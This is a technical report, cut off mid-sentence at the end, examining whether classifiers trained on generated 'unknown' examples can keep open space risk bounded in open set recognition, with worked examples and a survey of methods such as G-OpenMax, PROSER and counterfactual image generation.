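# Can synthetic unknowns bound open space risk in open set recognition?

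## Classifiers, unknown classes and generated training examples

Open set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from a fixed list of known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a face recognition system for a small group of people should name the members of the group and return "unknown" for anybody else. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, contrasted this task with the "closed set" setting of almost all earlier experiments in computer vision, where every class in the test data also appears in the training data.

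Nobody can collect training examples of everything that might appear in front of a camera. In one family of methods, a program fitted to the known-class data generates extra examples, which the training procedure labels "unknown". The classifier learns to reject these while it learns to tell the known classes apart. The question is whether this can ever come with a guarantee, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

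### Why every input gets a label

*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) illustrates the underlying problem with a simple nearest-mean classifier for four classes. Training averages the examples of each class, and a new input gets the label of the closest average. Except for ties, one average is always closest, so the four classes divide the entire plane between them and a point gets a label however far it is from the data.

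For example, suppose the four averages are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and all the training data lie within a few units of the origin. The rule assigns both (3, 2) and (1000, 800) to the class at (1, 1), because it picks the smallest of the four distances, however large that distance is. In *Managing the unknown*, a survey of the field, Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) call this the problem of over-occupied space, meaning that the known classes take up space that the training data don't justify giving them.

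A neural network classifier makes the same kind of comparison in its final step. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest logit.

The softmax function turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_C$ of the $C$ known classes into positive numbers that sum to one, $S_c = e^{l_c} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. People usually read these as probabilities, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. The known classes share all of the probability, so softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*.

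Maybe the confidence at least drops far from the data, so that a threshold would catch the strays? In the four-class example it does the opposite. Take minus the squared distance to each average as the logit. A few lines of algebra then give the confidence at a point $(x, y)$ with both coordinates positive:

$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{-4x})(1+e^{-4y})}.$$

At (0.1, 0.1), in the middle of the data, this is 0.36. At (1, 1), the class average and so its most typical point, it is 0.96. At (10, 8), well outside the data, it is about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1.

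This is not a quirk of nearest-mean classifiers. A ReLU network, the most common kind of neural network in this literature, stacks layers that take weighted sums of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine: it cuts the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Some regions stretch to infinity, and there the gaps between the logits normally keep growing, just as they do for the four averages. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input far enough drives the confidence towards 1. (Images have pixel values in a fixed range, so one cannot scale them up forever, and the authors say that the theorem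 does not directly apply to them.)

The obvious fix is to add a reject class, an extra logit that stands for "none of the known classes". The classifier rejects an input when that logit is the largest. Dhamija and colleagues trace the idea to an early proposal by Matan and others, who added a constant to the denominator of the softmax. A reject class in effect replaces that constant with a score that depends on the input. Dhamija and colleagues train the network without an extra output. They teach it to assign equal softmax probability to every known class when the input is a negative, meaning a training example from outside those classes, so that a confidence threshold will reject it. With both methods, the network learns what to reject from examples, which must be collected or generated.

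### Known classes, unknown classes and two kinds of negatives

The field takes its terms for classes from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) distinguish "known known" classes, which have labelled training examples, from "known unknown" classes, which supply labelled negatives, and "unknown unknown" classes, about which training offers no information. They also have "unknown known" classes, for which the training data contain a description but no examples. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "unknown known" for test samples from the known classes.

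Known classes are those with labelled training examples. Unknown classes have no examples at training time but may appear when the classifier is in use. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the set of all possible classes is infinite and the set of known classes is finite, so there are infinitely many unknown classes, and any negatives used in training can cover only a small subset of them.

Negatives are either real outliers or synthetic unknowns. Real outliers, also called "known unknowns" or the background or garbage class, are collected. Examples include photographs of background scenery for an object detector and handwritten letters for a network that reads digits. Synthetic unknowns are generated by a procedure fitted to the known-class data. The name is slightly misleading, because a synthetic unknown is a stand-in and need not belong to any class anyone will ever encounter.

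One reason to generate negatives rather than collect them is cost. Koch and colleagues (2023), in *LORD: Leveraging Open-Set Recognition with Unknown Data*, tried generated data to avoid depending on large and expensive background datasets, and found that it worked as a substitute in their experiments. Another reason is consistency with the assumptions of open set recognition, in which the unknown classes are supposed to be unavailable. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues remark that exposing a model to outliers during training, a common practice in the neighbouring field of out-of-distribution detection, clashes with those assumptions. A generator fitted only to the known classes avoids this conflict.

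Training with either kind of negative assumes that the network will generalise to other unknown classes. For background classes, Dhamija and colleagues state the assumption that if the network gives the training negatives a probability near 1 of being unknown, it will rate "unknown" above each known class for every input from every other unknown class. This is a strong assumption. They tested it with a small network that reads handwritten digits, using handwritten letters as the negatives and characters from the Devanagari script as the unknown classes. Most of the Devanagari characters fell in the network's region for the background class, but many others overlapped with the digits, some of them with high probabilities for a particular digit. This happened even though letters are fairly good negatives for this purpose, since they and the Devanagari characters are both pen strokes on a plain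 background.

### Two senses of "generative"

The word "generative" causes confusion, because it covers two quite different ways of dealing with unknown classes.

The first sense involves a generator, a model that turns random numbers into artificial examples. The best-known design is the generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other, one to produce examples and one to tell them from real data. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe how open set methods give the generated samples a new label that represents the unknown classes, then train the classifier on the real and artificial data together. The generator is no longer needed after training, because only the classifier decides what to accept.

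The second sense refers to a density model, which assigns a probability density to every point and so scores how typical an input is of the training data. The system accepts an input if its density is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. This requires no artificial examples, and the model stays in use after training because rejection depends on its scores.

The surveys classify these methods differently. Geng and colleagues put both under "generative model" and then divide that category into methods that generate instances and methods that do not. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues reserve "generative" for methods that synthesise fake unknowns, and they discuss a flow model (a network that computes densities) in a section on discriminative approaches. The same model can often do both jobs; a flow model, for example, can generate samples as well as compute densities. It is therefore safer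 to classify methods by how they use the model than by the type of model.

Density models are relevant to the question of guarantees, even though that question concerns generators that produce unknowns for training. A probability density integrates to one over the whole space, so it cannot stay above a fixed positive threshold everywhere in an unbounded space. A guarantee could rest on this kind of property, but the property does not make density models reliable in practice. Hein and colleagues cite reports of such models assigning high density to inputs from outside the classes they were supposed to model, and therefore preferred to change how the classifier is trained.

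### Uncertain is not unknown

Classifiers that can leave an input unlabeled are much older than open set recognition. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters. Wear in the printing or noise in the device can make a character hard to identify, and it is sometimes better to hand such a character to a person than to guess.

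Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and a rejection a smaller loss $\lambda$. If the most probable class has probability $p$ given the input, guessing that class has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the optimal rule is to reject whenever $p < 1-\lambda$. This is Chow's rule, and *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states it in the same form. A lower $\lambda$ means more rejections and fewer errors among the accepted inputs. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

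Applied to the four averages with $\lambda = 0.1$, the rule rejects any point with a confidence below 0.9. The rejected points form a cross along the two axes, with arms about 1.1 units wide that extend to infinity. Two or more classes are nearly tied at these points, and the centre of the cross lies in the middle of the training data. The rule accepts every point outside the cross, including (1000, 800).

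Chow's rule is doing its job here. It assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes and that the only doubt is which. By Bayes' theorem the probability of class $k$ given the input is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,P(j)},$$

where $p(x \mid k)$ is the density of class $k$ at $x$ and $P(k)$ is how common the class is. If some input is a billion times less likely under every class, the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor and the probability does not move. The information that the input is strange cancels out.

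Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right label, for example because the classes overlap, and more training data will often not help. Novelty rejection is for inputs too dissimilar from anything in the training set. They add that a rejector that filters inputs before the classifier, independently of it, typically serves only for novelty rejection, while one that uses the classifier's output can also detect ambiguity. A reject class is a third design, which merges the rejector into the classifier so that both are learned in the same training.

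As Boult and colleagues put it, "uncertain is not unknown". A smudged 4 that might be a 9 is uncertain even though it comes from a known class, and an input from an unknown class may not look uncertain. When Dhamija and colleagues trained their digit network without any negatives, it gave most of the Devanagari characters a high softmax score for some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject most of those characters would also have rejected most of the real digits.

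Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues build a two-class classifier that reports ambiguity and novelty separately. They use conformal prediction, which tests each label on its own. The method tentatively assigns the label to the new input, computes what fraction of the examples are at least as strange as the new one, and rejects the label if that fraction is too small. The input is ambiguous if both labels remain and novel if neither does. This works because the two fractions, unlike softmax scores, do not have to sum to one.

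This is still not open set recognition, because their error guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. They also always count an empty set of labels as an error, since they assume every input has one of the two labels. Geng and colleagues likewise object that reject options in general still work under the closed set assumption. The result also depends heavily on the measure of strangeness. If it were one minus the softmax score, the point (1000, 800) in the four-class example would seem perfectly ordinary.

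### The question in two parts

Barcina-Blanco and colleagues write that the key to generative methods is to synthesise samples representative of all possible unknown classes. But the generator has seen only known classes, and the number of unknown ones is infinite. This raises the question of what guarantees are possible when the samples are imperfect.

The first part of the question is whether a classifier that has trained on synthetic unknowns, and rejects every one of them, is guaranteed to keep its open space risk below some finite limit. Open space risk is roughly how much of the space far from the training data the classifier still accepts as known. A good benchmark score would not settle this, since a benchmark samples a few unknown classes and the limit has to hold for all of the space. A guarantee is a reasonable thing to ask for, because Boult and colleagues report that many open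 set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, although they consider the techniques of the time insufficient, especially for deep networks.

The second part is whether it matters that the examples come from known-class data. If the guarantee fails, the problem may be the generator, which learned from the known classes and may never produce anything far from them. In that case, better negatives could help, such as real outliers or points drawn uniformly from a large box without regard to the known classes. The problem may instead be teaching rejection by example. Any finite set of negatives leaves gaps, whatever their source, and something other than the examples would then have to determine what the classifier does between and beyond them.

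## What open space risk measures and when it is bounded

Open space risk is a ratio of volumes whose numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts as known. Papers define the denominator differently, and the definition determines whether it makes sense to call the risk unbounded.

A more natural measure would be the probability that the classifier accepts an input from an unknown class, but this depends on the distribution of such inputs, which nobody knows at training time. Scheirer and colleagues therefore used the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. Far from the training data, they treated every label, known or unknown, as equally likely. A probability distribution can't be constant over an infinite space, because its total must be one, so they drew a large ball around the data and set the risk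 proportional to volume inside it.

### Two denominators

Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier accepts $x$ as some known class, and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Call the large ball $S_o$ and pick a radius $r$. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define open space $O$ as what remains of $S_o$ after removing a ball of radius $r$ around every training example of the known classes. Write $N$ for the removed part, the space near the data. The formula of Scheirer and colleagues is then

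$$R_{\text{all}}(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

The denominator is all the space the classifier accepts, near the data or far from it, so the ratio never exceeds 1. Scheirer and colleagues presented this ratio as only one theoretical possibility. Geng and colleagues call it a qualitative description, because risk from classes that training gives no information about is hard to quantify.

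Boult and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, kept the numerator but divided by the accepted space near the training data:

$$R_{\text{near}}(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_N f(x)\,dx}.$$

This ratio can be arbitrarily large. Formally, the guarantee in question requires it to stay below some finite bound $B$.

Each of the two ratios determines the other. If the classifier accepts a volume $a$ near the data and a volume $b$ in open space, then $R_{\text{all}} = b/(a+b)$ and $R_{\text{near}} = b/a$, so $R_{\text{all}} = R_{\text{near}}/(1+R_{\text{near}})$. Requiring $R_{\text{near}} \le B$ is the same as requiring $R_{\text{all}} \le B/(1+B)$, which is below 1.

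For example, suppose that the input is a single number $x$. The training examples densely cover the stretch from 8 to 12 and $r$ is 1, so the known data fill $[7, 13]$. The classifier accepts every $x$ above 7, as a decision tree with a single split would. In one dimension the ball $S_o$ is just an interval around zero:

| $S_o$ | Accepted open space | $R_{\text{near}}$ | $R_{\text{all}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
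| $[-100, 100]$ | 87 | 87/6 = 14.5 | 87/93 = 0.935 |
| $[-1000, 1000]$ | 987 | 987/6 = 164.5 | 987/993 = 0.994 |
| growing without limit | grows without limit | tends to infinity | tends to 1 |

$R_{\text{all}}$ is at most 1 for any classifier, so it is never unbounded. "Unbounded open space risk" is meaningful only if it means that $R_{\text{near}}$ grows without limit as the ball grows or, equivalently, that $R_{\text{all}}$ tends to 1. The ball has to grow because, inside a fixed ball, both ratios are finite for any classifier that accepts some volume near the data.

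The ceiling also matters for training. Scheirer and colleagues define open set recognition as minimising $R_{\text{all}} + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal E}$, where $R_{\mathcal E}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Without the second term, a classifier could avoid all risk by accepting next to nothing. But the first term never exceeds 1, however much open space the classifier accepts. In the example, going from $[-100, 100]$ to $[-1000, 1000]$ adds 900 units of accepted open space but only about 0.06 to the penalty. If $\lambda_r$ is large, a small gain on the training data can outweigh the penalty for accepting an infinite stretch of open space. A classifier can therefore minimise this sum and still violate every finite $B$.

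Some later definitions omit the ball. Feng and Pasquali (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, define the risk as the fraction of all space labelled as known that lies outside the support of the training samples, with no outer limit on the space. For the half-line this fraction is infinity divided by infinity, so computing it requires restoring the ball and taking a limit. Their paper also shows that unbounded regions like the half-line occur in real classifiers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, divides the feature space into cells, some of them unbounded. Feng and Pasquali point out that all the points in an unbounded cell may have exactly the same proximity to the training examples, as the forest measures it, in which case a threshold on that proximity can't separate the distant part of the cell from the rest.

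Geng and colleagues count labelled negatives as known data, so open space excludes the region near them too. Under that definition, each synthetic unknown removes a small ball from open space, even if the classifier learns nothing from it. But finitely many balls have a finite total volume, so removing them cannot make an infinite risk finite. In this report, open space always means the space far from the examples of the known classes.

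The order of "every" and "some" also matters. A useful guarantee fixes $B$ first and then holds for every classifier that the training procedure might return. Suppose the procedure could return any rule that accepts the interval from 7 to $c$, for $c$ = 14, 15, 16 and so on. Each rule has a finite ratio, $R_{\text{near}} = (c-13)/6$, but no single $B$ bounds them all, so knowing that the result will have some finite risk is of little use.

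### The slab and a third denominator

The first method built on open space risk shows how easily the denominator can change unnoticed. A linear support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary and so accepts a half-space. Scheirer and colleagues put a ball of radius $r_y$ around the training data and a much larger one of radius $r_o$ around the same centre, and counted everything between the two as open space. For a half-space through the centre in $d$ dimensions, the share of accepted volume that lies in open space is

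$$1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d,$$

which tends to 1 as the outer ball grows. In high dimensions it hardly has to grow. One set of image features in their experiments had 3,780 dimensions, where an outer ball only twice as wide as the inner one already gives a value within about $10^{-1138}$ of 1.

Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. They argue that this slab has zero risk because its share of a ball's volume goes to zero as the ball grows. The share does go to zero, but this argument changes the denominator from the accepted space to the whole ball.

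We can add a second feature $y$ to the half-line example and let the known data fill the square with $x$ from 7 to 13 and $y$ from −3 to 3. The slab accepts every point with $x$ from 7 to 13, whatever $y$ is. Inside a disc of radius 1,000 around the origin, the slab has an area of about 12,000, or 0.4% of the disc, but the square accounts for only 36 of that. So $R_{\text{all}}$ is 0.997 and $R_{\text{near}}$ is about 332. As the disc grows, they tend to 1 and to infinity, so by the formula in the same paper, the slab is as bad in the limit as the half-plane it replaced.

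The slab is still an improvement on the half-plane, since it accepts far less of any large disc. Scheirer and colleagues recognised that the limit is the same for every slab, and they used a different risk for training. Let $t$ be the thickness of the slab divided by the thickness needed to hold all the positive training data. Their risk is $t + 1/t$ plus terms for the margins next to the two planes. The sum $t + 1/t$ is smallest at $t = 1$, where the slab just fits the data, and is infinite for a half-space. Minimising this risk is sensible, but it measures thickness in only one direction and places no limit on volume.

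### Infinite reach without infinite volume

"Unbounded" can also describe the acceptance region, meaning that the region contains points arbitrarily far from the data. This condition is weaker than infinite volume.

Take the square again, and let the classifier accept one more region, a thin spike that starts at $x = 13$ and runs to the right forever, with $y$ between 0 and $1/(x-12)^2$. Its area is

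$$\int_{13}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{(x-12)^2} = 1.$$

The square has an area of 36, so $R_{\text{near}}$ is 1/36, or about 0.03, regardless of the disc's size. This classifier satisfies any reasonable bound on the risk, even though it accepts the point (1,000,000, 0).

The spike fails the informal standard with which Scheirer and colleagues introduce the subject, that a label should apply only up to some distance from known data. But their formula measures volume, and by that measure the spike is harmless. In a space with finitely many dimensions, any region that stays within some distance of the data has finite volume, but a region can also have finite volume while extending arbitrarily far from the data.

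If the spike thins out more slowly, with height $1/(x-12)$, its area up to $x = R$ is $\ln(R-12)$, which grows without limit, so the risk is unbounded. But the area grows so slowly that $R_{\text{near}}$ is only 0.38 at $R$ = 1,000,000 and doesn't reach 1 until $R$ is about $4 \times 10^{15}$. We therefore can't use a proof that the risk is infinite to judge its size at any scale that matters in use.

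For the ReLU networks common in this field, the two senses of "unbounded" coincide. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and within each piece the points where a given logit is the largest also form a flat-sided convex region. If a convex region has some interior and extends to infinity, a small ball inside it can slide forever in some direction without leaving the region. The ball sweeps out an infinite volume, so the region cannot be a spike that tapers to nothing. With a reject class on such a network, the volume accepted in open space is therefore infinite if the accepted part of any piece has some interior and extends to infinity.

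### Images, where the risk is always finite

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply directly to images. The fixed range also makes it easy to keep open space risk finite. If pixels are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual format for handwritten digits, is a point in a 784-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. No classifier can accept more than that volume, so $R_{\text{near}}$ is finite as long as the classifier accepts some volume near the data, whether or not it trained on synthetic unknowns.

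Finite does not mean small, however. Suppose that there are 60,000 training images and that the radius $r$ is 1. A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has the volume

$$\frac{\pi^{392}}{392!} \approx 7 \times 10^{-654},$$

so all 60,000 balls together have a volume of at most about $4 \times 10^{-649}$. (It is "at most" because balls can overlap or stick out of the cube.) A classifier that accepts every image therefore has an $R_{\text{near}}$ of at least $10^{648}$. One that rejects all but a billionth of the cube still has about $10^{639}$ if it keeps the space near the data. An ordinary double-precision number cannot even represent the denominator, since the smallest positive value in that format is around $10^{-324}$. A program that computed the ratio directly would divide by zero.

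These figures depend heavily on the radius $r$, which is arbitrary. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one black pixel white, or to shifting all 784 pixels by about 9 of 255 grey levels. The upper limit on the volume near the data rises to about $10^{-412}$ at $r = 2$ and about $10^{-100}$ at $r = 5$. Near $r = 6.7$ it passes 1, the volume of the whole cube, and is no longer informative. A seemingly small change in $r$ can therefore change the ratio by hundreds of orders of magnitude, far more than most differences between classifiers could.

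For images, requiring only that the risk be finite excludes almost no classifiers. One remedy is to fix a bound $B$ in advance. With $r = 1$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the accepted open space may take up at most about $10^{-645}$ of the cube. A classifier that accepts only points within distance 1 of a training image would meet this requirement, but no experiment with randomly drawn images could confirm that it does. The other remedy is to measure volume in an unbounded space, such as the space of the network's logits.

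### The choice of coordinates

Measuring the volume somewhere else is a bigger step than it may seem. Take the half-line example and replace $x$ with

$$z = \frac{x}{1+|x|}.$$

This map is continuous and squeezes the whole number line into the interval between −1 and 1. Because the map is invertible, the classifier can still give every input the same label as before. In the new coordinate, the known data fill the interval from 7/8 to 13/14, which has length 3/56. The accepted open space runs from 13/14 to 1 and has length 1/14. So $R_{\text{near}}$ drops from infinity to 4/3, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is 4/7.

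Conversely, if the original measurement was $z$, the risk was 4/3, and using the inverse map to rewrite the data in terms of $x$ makes it infinite. For images, as a pixel value $p$ varies strictly between 0 and 1, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ ranges over the whole number line, and a classifier that accepts every image has infinite risk in those coordinates.

The fact that open space risk is a ratio doesn't help, because the map stretches the numerator and the denominator by different amounts. The stretch cancels if it is the same everywhere, as it is for every invertible linear map and for some non-linear ones. Bendale and Boult prove that a bound on the risk survives a linear transformation of the features. (A projection onto fewer dimensions needs more care, and a deep network is not linear.)

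Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a related point about probability densities. Many methods flag an input as anomalous if its density is low. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the density at the new point $f(x)$ is the old density divided by the factor by which $f$ stretches volume around $x$:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

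For example, suppose the known data on the half-line have the uniform density 1/6 between 7 and 13. The derivative of $z$ is $1/(1+x)^2$, so the density in $z$ is $(1+x)^2/6$, which is about 10.7 at $x = 7$ and 32.7 at $x = 13$. These two inputs are equally typical when judged by density in $x$, but their densities in $z$ differ by a factor of about three. The probability of an input between 7 and 10, however, is one half in either coordinate.

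Le Lan and Dinh start with a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space and any continuous score that stays above some fixed positive number. They prove that there is an invertible map after which the density at every point equals the score. The map keeps all coordinates but the last, which it stretches at each point by the old density divided by the desired score. In the formula above, the old density then cancels, leaving the score. So one could make any chosen set of typical inputs look atypical, even with a perfect model of the data.

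They illustrate this with single coloured pixels drawn from a mixture they designed. Most of the pixels are nearly black and a few are white, so a person would pick out the white ones as odd. But white and near-black have the same density, about $10^{-3}$, because the white pixels fall in a much smaller region of colour space. One particular dark grey has a density of only $10^{-4}$, so a density threshold rejects that grey rather than white.

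Both problems come from the use of volume. A density is probability per unit of volume, and Le Lan and Dinh trace its instability to the volume in the denominator. Open space risk is defined by volume alone, so it is fully subject to the same instability.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an input should not depend on the coordinates. Someone working on open set recognition could consistently reject this principle and treat the coordinates as part of the problem statement. The definition of open space already contains a radius, and "far from the training data" has no meaning until someone has chosen a notion of distance. But whether a classifier's risk is finite then depends partly on how someone chose to measure the inputs, and that choice needs a justification. Le Lan and Dinh observe that raw input features rarely have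 one, and that distance between raw features seldom tracks difference in meaning.

Probabilities avoid this defect. If we fix a distribution over inputs, the probability that an input lies in open space and the classifier accepts it is the same in all coordinates, provided that the distribution and the regions change along with them. But someone has to choose the distribution. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about density ratios, which compare the data's density with that of a background distribution. These ratios also stay the same when the coordinates change, but they require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

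### Redefinitions for networks

Work on deep networks has usually considered open space risk outside the input space. OpenMax, a layer that replaces softmax, estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. Miller (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, describes it as one of the first open set classifiers for image networks and notes that it addresses open space risk in logit space. A bound on the risk in logit space may not bound the risk in input space.

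Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, define open space by a network's output rather than by distance, because they think the usual picture of closed balls around the data suits only a few of the older, shallow models. They give each known class its own small network, which is trained to separate that class from the rest and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The accepted space of a class is where its score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The open part of that space is where the score is also more than a margin $r$ below the lowest score of any training example of the class. The risk is the volume of the open part divided by the volume of the accepted space.

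This greatly changes what the quantity measures. If the half-line classifier uses the sigmoid score $1/(1+e^{-(x-7)})$ with $\delta = 0.5$, it still accepts every $x$ above 7. The lowest-scoring training example is at $x = 8$, with a score of 0.73. With a margin of 0.1, the open part contains the accepted points with scores below 0.63, which lie between 7 and about 7.54. Every point to the right of that counts as safe, including $x = 1{,}000{,}000$, because its score is higher than those of the training data. Inside $[-1000, 1000]$ the redefined risk is about 0.0005, and it tends to 0 as the interval grows, whereas the 2013 ratio for the same classifier tends to 1.

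The redefinition captures doubtful points that only just clear the threshold, but it can miss inputs far from the data, because the network is often confident about them. Jang and Kim also recalibrate the scores with a statistical model of extreme values. Still, a low risk under their definition doesn't imply a bound as Boult and colleagues define it, and results for one definition do not carry over to the other.

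### Volume and error rate

When a classifier is in use, the error rate that matters is the fraction of unknown-class inputs it accepts. This is the probability of the acceptance region under $P_U$, the distribution of the unknown inputs that actually arrive. It equals the region's share of the volume only if the unknowns are spread evenly over the space, which was the assumption behind the principle of indifference. There is no reason to expect photographs or handwriting to be spread evenly.

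Open space risk does not determine how often a rule wrongly accepts unknown inputs. The rule that accepts every number above 7 has unbounded risk, yet it makes no errors on unknown inputs if they are all negative. The rule that accepts exactly $[7, 13]$ has zero open space risk, but if an unknown class lies between 9 and 10, the rule accepts every member of it. Open space risk excludes such errors by design because it counts only what the rule accepts far from the training data, and an unknown class that resembles a known one lies close to that data.

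In the first experiments in the field, Scheirer and colleagues evaluated the 1-vs-set machine by counting errors, although they had motivated it by volume. In one test they trained on a single class of interest, with a few negatives from five other classes, and then tested on images from 87 negative classes. Accuracy would have been misleading because, as they point out, a classifier that finds one of 100 positive images and rejects all of 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate. They instead used the F-measure, which combines the share of positives that the classifier finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and which is about 0.02 for that classifier. The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than the ordinary linear machines in all but one of the comparisons. They therefore classified the test images better, even though the slab each one accepts includes an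 infinite volume of open space.

*Towards Open Set* (Bendale, 2016), which proposes OpenMax, reports a proof that the method has bounded open space risk. It also reports that OpenMax greatly reduces the number of obvious errors a deep network makes. Neither claim implies the other, because the first is about a region and the second is about a collection of test images.

Bounding open space risk can increase the error rate on known classes. Bendale and Boult prove that, for certain scores that decrease with distance from the training examples, some threshold reduces open space risk to zero. They add that at this threshold the classifier may generalise minimally or not at all. It could then reject new examples of the classes it was trained to recognise.

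## How synthetic unknowns are made and why they land where the classifier is uncertain

Training on a synthetic unknown directly corrects the classifier only at that example's location. Its effect elsewhere depends on how the network generalises, so placement matters. In the four-class example, the worst mistakes are confident ones at distant points such as (1000, 800), but most methods put their samples between the known classes or just outside them, where the classifier is often already undecided.

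### Mixing the known classes

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, produce synthetic unknowns by mixing class labels. Their method, G-OpenMax, starts with a conditional generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ receives random numbers $z$ and a class label $c$. The label is a vector with a single 1 in it, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first of three classes. A discriminator $D$ estimates whether an image is a real member of the class that comes with it. Training solves

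$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,c}[\log D(x,c)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c}[\log(1 - D(G(z,c),c))],$$

so the generator learns to produce images that pass for real members of each class.

After training the generator, Ge and colleagues give it labels that match no class. They draw all but one of a label's entries from a distribution such as the normal, and set the last so that the entries sum to 1. The label (0.5, 0.5, 0) specifies an even mixture of the first two classes. Entries can also be negative, as in (0.8, 0.6, −0.4), so not every mixture is strictly an interpolation. A network trained on the known classes then classifies each generated image, and Ge and colleagues keep the image as a synthetic unknown if the predicted class differs from the one with the largest entry in its label.

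They explicitly base this on the assumption that unknown classes lie in a subspace that also contains the known ones, although open space is infinitely large in theory. They set aside test objects from a different dataset. For a system trained on English letters, the unknowns would be other characters, not colour photographs.

Zhou, Ye and Zhan, in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, mix examples inside the classifier, which requires no separate generator. Their method, PROSER, splits the network at a hidden layer. The first part, $\varphi_{\text{pre}}$, turns an image into a vector of activations. For two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ from different classes, PROSER computes

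$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\,\varphi_{\text{pre}}(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\varphi_{\text{pre}}(x_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The rest of the network processes this vector as usual, and the training procedure labels the result "unknown". Zhou and colleagues also train the reject logit to come second on every known example, right behind the correct class, so that it acts as a threshold that varies with the input.

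The stated reason for using mixtures is that the space between two clusters is often a region of low confidence. In the four-class example, the midpoint between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0), where the confidence is 0.49. The midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is the origin, where the confidence is 0.25, the lowest possible with four classes. Every mixture lies on a line segment between two known examples, so at the layer where the mixing happens, no synthetic unknown can leave the convex hull of the known data, the smallest convex region that contains all of it.

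Mixing can also produce examples that belong to a known class. If three classes sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the midpoint of the outer two is a typical example of the middle one, and training would teach the network to reject it. Zhou and colleagues think this problem could be fatal to mixing raw pixels. They expect it to be less serious in a hidden layer, because the network can rearrange its features as it trains.

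### Searching for low scores

Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image and alter it until the classifier no longer recognises it. They first train an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a short latent vector, and a generator $G$, which reconstructs the image from that vector. For a training image $x$, they then look for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\,l_i(G(z))}\Big),$$

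where $l_i$ is the classifier's logit for known class $i$. The first term keeps the new vector close to the original. The second is small only if all the known-class logits are low; it equals minus the log-probability of a reject class whose logit is always zero. Neal and colleagues follow the gradient for a fixed number of steps, decode the result and add it to the training data as an unknown.

Ideally, a synthetic unknown would be an image just across the true boundary between the known classes and everything else. No available function tests for that, so the method uses low classifier scores as a substitute. It also assumes that known and unknown classes share the same latent space.

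For the four-class example, suppose the encoder and generator leave points unchanged, and write the logits as $l_i = 2\mu_i \cdot x - 2$, where $\mu_i$ is the average of class $i$. For a sample that starts at (1, 1), the minimum is at about (0.53, 0.53). The sample moves about halfway towards the centre of the data, and the confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.80.

However, the negative squared distance to each class average works equally well as a logit for this classifier. It differs from the first version by $\|x\|^2$ for every class, so the labels and softmax probabilities are the same. With these logits the sample hardly moves, and its small step is outwards, away from the other classes. So where the sample ends up depends on the overall level of the logits. Ordinary softmax training on known classes doesn't determine that level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities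 unchanged.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train the generator and the classifier together. The objective for the generator and its discriminator is

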